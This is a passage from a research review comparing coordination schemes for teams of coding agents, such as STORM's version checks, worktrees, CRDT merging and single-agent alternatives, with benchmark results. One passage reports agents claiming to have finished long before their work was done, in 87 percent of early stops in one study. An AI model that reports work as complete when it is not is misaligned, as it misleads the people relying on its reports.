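3. When the worker submits an edit, STORM compares the whole record with the current versions. The edit is valid only if, for every file the worker has read, the version it read is still the current version.
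4. STORM saves a valid edit. Otherwise it rejects the edit and sends back the current text of the file, the changes since the worker last read it, and a list of any other files on its record that have changed.
5. The rejected worker gets a short reservation on the file it was editing. Without this, two workers could keep invalidating each other's edits.

Workers also put an intent comment, such as `# worker_1: require a currency so that totals don't mix`, above each block they write or change. They can't message each other, so they rely on these comments to learn what other workers were trying to do.

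In the example from the first section, one worker changed `load` in `storage.py` while another wrote a call to the old version in `report.py`. Under STORM, the same work could go like this:

| Event | Current `storage.py` | Current `report.py` | Versions the second worker has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second worker reads both files | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| First worker changes `load` | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
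| Second worker submits `report.py`, and STORM rejects it | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Second worker reads `storage.py` again | 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Second worker resubmits, and STORM accepts | 2 | 2 | 2 and 1 |

STORM rejects the edit because `storage.py` has changed from version 1 to version 2, even though nobody else has edited `report.py`. The rejection message gives only the version numbers for `storage.py`, so the worker has to read the file again. It then sees that `load` needs a currency and corrects the call. The reservation covers `report.py` but not `storage.py`, so a worker that relies on a frequently edited file could be rejected several times in a row.

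### What the check misses, and what it rejects needlessly

The check would have missed this conflict if the edits had come in the opposite order. If the second worker had saved `report.py` before the first worker changed `load`, STORM would have accepted that edit because `storage.py` was still at version 1. It would also have accepted the first worker's edit, because that worker had never read `report.py`. The program would then have been broken, and STORM would have rejected nothing unless the second worker tried another edit. A notification like CoAgent's could have warned the second worker if it was still running.

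The rule also needs a complete record of what each worker relies on. STORM's manager summarises the project for its workers so that they don't have to explore it themselves. When a worker relies on that summary, STORM has no recorded file version to check. Workers can also change files from the terminal, which STORM can detect afterwards but not prevent.

Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, measured how much an automatic log of agents' reads can miss. The log captured 26.1 percent of the information that agents used in a single step. Over a whole session, it captured more, but less than 70 percent by Khan's corrected estimate. S-Bus logs web requests instead of files, so STORM's record could be either more or less complete than S-Bus's log.

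Even with a perfect record, STORM can accept incompatible edits from two workers if neither has read the other's files. For example, one worker might use cents and the other euros. In STORM's failed runs, many of the remaining faults appeared after it had accepted the edits. They included wrong results, missing functions and mismatched types.

The rule also rejects harmless edits. If two workers change different functions in one file, the second has to read the file again and resubmit. A file that many workers need to edit, such as `__init__.py`, can delay the whole team. Even correcting a typo in a comment raises the version number. Workers who read many files have the most trouble, because a change to any file on their record is enough to get their edit rejected.

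Liu and colleagues do not report how many rejections were unnecessary. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this for server operations such as restarting a job or granting access. They made 1,600 changes that did not affect the safety of the planned operation, and a version check blocked the operation in 80 percent of these cases. A check of the specific conditions that made the operation safe blocked none. The 80 percent depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for code. The more specific check also requires someone to list the conditions in advance, and it missed all five kinds of hazard that the researchers left off the list.

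When the model had to supply the number of the version it had read, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when the software used its own record. The models tested were small, and larger ones would probably copy the number more reliably, but keeping the record in software avoids the problem.

Huang (2026), in *ATM*, proposes checking parts of a file instead of the whole file, so that edits to separate functions could proceed at the same time. The evidence so far shows that such a system can run, but not that it produces better programs.

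### Instructions, worktrees and write-time checks compared

Two studies, one by Geng and Neubig and one by Liu and colleagues, compared worktrees with a shared copy governed only by instructions. The first two columns of scores come from Geng and Neubig's test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others come from Liu and colleagues' test with Sonnet 4.6. The costs cover all 16 libraries and are calculated from the published cost per point.

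| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite (4.5) | PaperBench (4.5) | Commit0-Lite (4.6) | Weighted (4.6) | Cost (4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 20.7 | $66 |
| Instructions only | 56.1 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 24.0 | $185 |
| Worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 24.6 | $212 |
| STORM without intent comments | – | – | 70.9 | 26.6 | $213 |
| STORM | – | – | 82.5 | 46.2 | $292 |

Geng and Neubig found that worktrees did better than instructions alone on both benchmarks, with the larger gain on PaperBench. They suggest that instructions work better on Commit0-Lite because the manager can see which files exist, whereas on PaperBench it has to invent the structure. The worktree teams also took fewer steps, so extra work doesn't explain their better results.

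In Liu and colleagues' test, the two arrangements scored almost the same. One possible explanation is that Sonnet 4.6 is better than 4.5 at staying within its assigned files, although Liu and colleagues report that workers still often broke the rules and overwrote each other's code. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the gaps on Commit0-Lite are only 3.0 and 1.6 points in the two tests, and the collapse on chardet described earlier alone lowered the worktree average by 6.2 points.

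STORM's lead over worktrees is harder to attribute to chance. Across the three models and 16 libraries, STORM scored higher in 28 of the 48 comparisons, lower in 8 and the same in 12. But the write-time checks may not account for most of this lead. Without intent comments, STORM's lead with Sonnet shrank from 18.7 points to 7.1, and its weighted lead from 21.6 points to 2.0. Liu and colleagues did not report testing the comments without the checks, so a shared copy with instructions and comments might do nearly as well. The full system also cost 38 percent more than the worktree team and took about 13 hours instead of 8.6.

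Some of the worktree runs also appear to have stopped early. The Sonnet runs on chardet and pyjwt cost $3.20 and $2.20, compared with an average of $13 per library. If the team had matched the single agent on those two, its average score would have been 75.9 instead of 63.8. The DeepSeek V4 Pro run on voluptuous scored zero and has no recorded cost or time, so it may never have finished. Researchers developing worktrees as their own method might have investigated and repeated such runs.

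Each group found that its own design worked best, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of STORM. On PaperBench with Sonnet 4.6, STORM scored only 1.4 points higher than the worktree team. The evidence so far supports adding intent comments, which are easy to try, more than it supports replacing worktrees.

Liu and colleagues also compared how often the manager accepted submitted work. With four workers, worktree teams made 3.81 submissions per run, and the manager accepted 91.8 percent of them. It accepted 81.2 percent from STORM teams with a limit of four workers and 67.1 percent from those with a limit of eight. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to stricter checking. These rates come from the manager's reviews, so they don't show how often the version check rejected an edit. A high acceptance rate also doesn't mean that the merged program works, since the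 worktree teams had the highest rate and the lowest scores.

The library jinja is a closer comparison. In the worktree run, several parts of the project depended on `utils.py`, but this became clear only when one worker's changes caused a merge conflict. The manager sent the work back, and the same worker repaired it in a second round. In the STORM run, the manager noticed the dependency while planning. It gave `utils.py` and `async_utils.py` to one worker and scheduled the files that relied on them for later. The manager accepted the work at its first review.

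STORM passed 47 percent of jinja's tests and the worktree team passed 6 percent. Liu and colleagues use the case to show the value of dealing with conflicts early, but the manager's plan seems to have prevented the conflict, and a manager using worktrees could have made the same plan. The merge conflict also can't explain the whole gap, because the worktree team still scored 6 percent after repairing it.

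### Documents that merge automatically

Some shared online documents let several people type at once without locks or merges. These documents use a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which stores text so that all copies become identical once they have received the same edits. If two people insert text in the same place, the document keeps both insertions in a fixed order.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) applied this to coding agents. One agent writes an outline of the program with placeholders for the missing parts, and up to five others fill them in. To claim a placeholder, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks whether its name is still there. If two agents claim the same placeholder, a fixed rule determines which name stays. The agents see each other's code as it appears and can adapt to it. At the end, another agent looks for inconsistencies and tries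 to fix them.

Pugachev used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build six small web applications, each 50 times with agents working in turn and 50 times in parallel.

| Application | Seconds in turn | Seconds in parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7% | −12% |
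| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39% | +189% |

The three applications that took longer are the ones Pugachev classified as highly coupled. In the timer, for example, several parts of the screen depend on the same clock. But Pugachev judged the coupling by reading the finished code. The parallel agents also wrote far more code for these three applications, which could explain the delay. Parallel agents wrote each character faster in five of the six applications, but that doesn't help a user who didn't need the extra code. A language model rated the programs almost equally overall, at 56.5 out of 100 for parallel work and 56.0 for work in turn.

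Automatic merging prevents lost text, but the combined code can still be wrong. If two agents insert incompatible versions of `load`, the document keeps both. Pugachev estimates that such semantic conflicts affect 5 to 10 percent of runs, after inspecting 60, but also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, so the true rate is unclear. Khan found a similar problem when several agents wrote one shared text. Every result contained contradictions when all contributions were kept, compared with 86 percent of results when later contributions replaced earlier ones.

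In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested whether automatic merging works better when agents also claim files. Their agents, running on Sonnet 4.6, had ten minutes to build financial ledger software, and a language model scored each program from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents with separate copies | 0.456 | 12 |
| Two agents with automatically merging files | 0.575 | 11 |
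| The same, with instructions to coordinate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with instructions, file claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

Automatic merging alone barely improved on a single agent. Adding claims and messages to the instructions raised the score by 0.081, but there were so few runs that the gain could be due to chance. Cho and Lee did not use git to merge the separate copies. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one, so the low score for separate copies is not evidence against worktrees.

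## Getting the same gain from one agent

A single agent that writes all the code has no simultaneous edits to reconcile. Whether it can match a team depends on what the team contributes, and with GPT-5.6 Sol that was seldom parallel coding. In one set of team runs on the 30 random ProgramBench programs, Lyu and colleagues counted 331 workers, and only two of them wrote any of the program's source code. Nearly all the others ran the original program and reported what it did. File coupling between workers can therefore hardly explain those results.

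Lyu and colleagues suggest that a team supplies three other things: more checking, workers that start with an empty conversation, and code divided into more files. They tested the first two by giving them to a single agent, but only observed the third.

### Checking more before stopping

The checking experiment used 16 of the 18 programs that ProgramBench rates as hard. The researchers ran a single agent, a team, and a single agent with an added instruction they call the probe sentence. The instruction was to try every command, option and input format of the original program before writing code, record the exact results, and check the new program against them before finishing.

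| Model | Score, one agent | Gain with workers | Gain with the probe sentence | Extra cost, workers | Extra cost, probe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 | +6.7 | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 | +0.8 | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 | −1.5 | +176% | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence gave a single agent about three quarters of the team's gain for less than a fifth of the extra cost. On atlas, a database schema tool, single agents passed an average of 47 percent of the tests for $2.20. Single agents given the probe sentence passed 75 percent for $3.80, and teams passed 77 percent for $31.

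Lyu and colleagues read 17 of the ordinary single-agent runs to see why they ended so early. Every agent had stopped right after one of its own checks passed, but the checks were narrow. On skeema, a database tool, no agent tested its program against a reachable database server. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, the agents captured normal output and error messages together, so they didn't notice that their programs sent error messages to the wrong place. That mistake alone made at least 56 hidden tests fail in each run.

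The average gain comes mostly from four programs: atlas, broot, gittype and skeema. On these, the probe sentence added 21.3 points and a team added 21.1. On the other 11 programs with a score for both, the probe sentence added 1.4 points and a team added 4.2. The researchers ran every setup at least twice on the four programs and got similar results each time, so those gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the probe sentence also made agents work 55 percent longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of better checking from that of more work.

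The instruction did not help with the two newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol compared its program with the original a median of 10 times with the instruction and 19 times without it. The instruction also did not help GPT-5.6 Sol in dsh, DeepSeek's open-source software for running agents. The average there on the same four programs was 60.9 without the instruction and 57.5 with it, in one run of each.

NL2Repo provides no original program to run, so Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. On four hard libraries, the agent's average score fell from 60.8 to 34.1, while a team averaged 64.9. One of the eight runs scored zero because the agent left two copies of the package in the workspace, which prevented installation. Each of the other seven also scored below every run without the instruction on the same library, and the researchers do not explain why.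 It is therefore safer to test such an instruction on one's own project before relying on it.

Samway and colleagues' prompt to plan, implement and verify also had uneven effects. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol and raised a single agent's score by 2 to 3 points with two cheaper models, but slightly lowered it with Claude Opus 4.7.

Another of their experiments suggests that workers help on ProgramBench mainly by gathering information. A GPT-5.6 Sol manager had between 2 and 16 cheap workers that only explored the original program. With 16 workers instead of 2, they ran the program 109 times per task instead of 15, and the score rose by 2.2 points. When the workers wrote code instead, having more than four did not help. The experiment did not test a single agent told to run the original program 109 times.

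### Starting again with an empty conversation

To test the effect of a new conversation, Lyu and colleagues let single agents work for 8 to 12 hours on delta, solar and lightningcss, a tool that compresses web style sheets. By then, the scores were rising only slowly. They then continued from the same code in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation, which Codex shortens automatically when it gets too long. In the other, a new agent with an empty conversation took over every three hours.

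The new sessions were ahead after an hour in all six comparisons (three programs, each with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol). With GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead was only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The final scores differed clearly only for delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. At a total cost of $153, two chains of new sessions reached 91.7 and 89.3, while the agent with the old conversation reached 82.5. A team that built delta from scratch reached 90.1 for the same money.

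The agent that resumed its conversation had become preoccupied with syntax highlighting. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original program concerned highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests did. The new agents read the notes and the manual, tried many different features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests. The old agent's focus had narrowed before Codex shortened the conversation, so forgetting does not explain the narrowing. But this is only one resumed run, and on the other two programs the old conversation did little harm.

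Lyu and colleagues also gave the same code to a new team, to test whether workers help beyond the benefit of starting with an empty conversation. They compared scores at the point where the team had cost as much as the chain of single agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team was 2.3 points ahead on delta, 0.9 ahead on solar and 2.3 behind on lightningcss, all within the variation between reruns. The delta figure overstates the team's performance because it omits the GPT-5.6 Sol team that left conflict markers in the code. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team was about 1.5 points behind. The team was faster, making its gains within three hours while the chains ran for twelve.

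These new agents kept the existing code. Abandoning an attempt altogether is riskier. As *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out, it helps only if a new attempt is more likely than the old one to succeed with the remaining budget.

### Code divided into more files

On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team scored 84.0 and the single agent 75.2 after each had spent $260. Every chain of new sessions also stayed below the team's score. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team had divided its code among 22 files, none with more than 12 percent of the total. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest that modular code, meaning code divided into many files and short functions, accounts for the remaining gap.

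This link is only an observation, because the researchers did not test a single agent with the team's file structure and everything else unchanged. The team on delta also checked more of the program's features against the original, covering 74 of 85 within an hour, while the single agent covered 31.

Other results count against this explanation. On lightningcss, the GPT-5.6 Sol single agent also wrote one file, but it did as well as the team. The GPT-6.1 Sol chains that matched a team on delta started from code with 89 percent of its lines in one file. Across 20 programs in ordinary runs, the correlation between the team's lead and how many more files it wrote was only 0.10. The original delta isn't neatly layered either, since 49 of its 76 files depend on one another in a loop.

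In one experiment that comes close to a direct test, a single agent received the team's instructions, which included splitting the program into modules and testing each one, but could not start workers. It averaged 57.6 on delta over three four-hour runs, compared with 54.1 for an ordinary single agent and 67.9 for the team. The instructions therefore account for at most about a quarter of the team's lead.

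### Can one agent use a larger budget?

These results seem to conflict with Geng and Neubig's finding that doubling a single agent's step limit barely changed its score. On quinn, adding workers had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 18.4 points in ordinary runs. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to continue each time it stopped, it scored 99.0 after 4.3 hours and $60. A team scored about 96.7 for the same money.

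Part of the explanation is that agents often stop long before they reach a limit. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that 66 percent of runs on AutoLab, a benchmark of long tasks, ended because the agent stopped, typically after using 32 percent of its budget. In 87 percent of those cases, the agent claimed to have finished. An agent's current score did not predict when it would stop.

Models also differ in whether they can use extra time. When the researchers told MiniMax-M3 to continue on delta, it said it was done ten times in a row, and its score did not improve. Opus 5.5 stopped on atlas at 81.7 and reached 91.1 after being told to continue, although another run reached 91.7 without that prompt. The older result may therefore be right for the models Geng and Neubig tested.

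On small repairs, the problem can be the reverse, with agents continuing to work after their own tests have passed. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened often in a study of about 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping when the tests passed could have saved 1 to 57 percent of the cost, depending on the model and the software that ran it. But the study did not establish that a rule for stopping early would preserve the quality of the fixes.

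Better tests may help more than extra time or agents. For the library sqlparse, Lyu and colleagues showed agents 93 of the 461 tests that were otherwise hidden and scored them on the rest. The single agent's score rose from 71.5 to 86.7, while the team's rose from 82.0 to about 86.6. The team's 10.5-point lead disappeared, but only one single-agent run and two team runs had access to the visible tests.

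Another option is to give the single agent more time. In six pairs of runs on delta and solar, Opus 5.5 worked either alone for four hours or with workers for two. The budgets were roughly similar, since the team cost about 1.8 times as much as the single agent over the first two hours. On average, the single agent scored 66.5 on delta to the team's 70.5, and 71.4 on solar to the team's 69.6. With both time limits doubled, the team led by 2.9 points on delta and 10.2 on solar, but it cost 2.3 times as much on delta and 1.6 times as much on solar.

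Outside coding, Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that, given the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. They argue that information can get lost when agents pass it to one another. That argument applies less well to coding, where a worker can get new information by running a program.

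### Do stronger models need workers less?

The average gain from workers fell with each newer GPT Sol model. Lyu and colleagues attribute this mainly to single agents that check their work for longer before stopping. Their results for individual programs show that the decline comes from only five of the 16:

| Average gain from workers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| atlas, broot, gittype and skeema | 21.1 | 10.9 (without broot) | 3.0 |
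| quinn | 18.4 | −9.0 | −28.4 |
| The other 11 programs | 3.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

On the first four programs, the single agent's average score rose from 57 to 87, which left little for workers to add. On atlas, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88 percent of the tests and a team passed 90. The loss on quinn came from the faulty client module described earlier. On the other 11 programs, the gain did not shrink.

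The benefit seems to have moved to programs that a single agent can now mostly build but not finish. On the seven programs where a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 60 to 80 percent of the tests, adding workers raised the score by an average of 8.0 points, compared with 4.0 on the same programs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these figures come from one run per setup, and grouping programs by the single agent's score can exaggerate the gain, because an unlucky single-agent run makes the team look better.

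The largest programs did not necessarily gain the most from added workers. The original ffmpeg has two million lines of code, and a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed only 12.7 percent of its tests. Adding workers raised the score by 2.0 points, and by no more than 3.2 points with either older model. A project may be so large that neither one agent nor a small team gets far in an hour or two.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its threshold for when teams stop helping, described earlier, predicted correctly in 94 percent of the cases used to check it. Those cases came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so they are weak evidence about larger projects.

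A single agent running a newer model looks like a better choice here than a team running an older one. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent scored 73.5 on the 16 hard programs, while a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 65.2 and cost about three times as much at the same token prices.

Newer managers also use more of their workers' code. On atlas, broot, gittype and skeema, GPT-5.6 Sol's workers wrote none of the final code, while GPT-6.1 Sol's wrote 42 to 72 percent of it. File coupling may therefore matter more for newer teams, even where their average gain is smaller.
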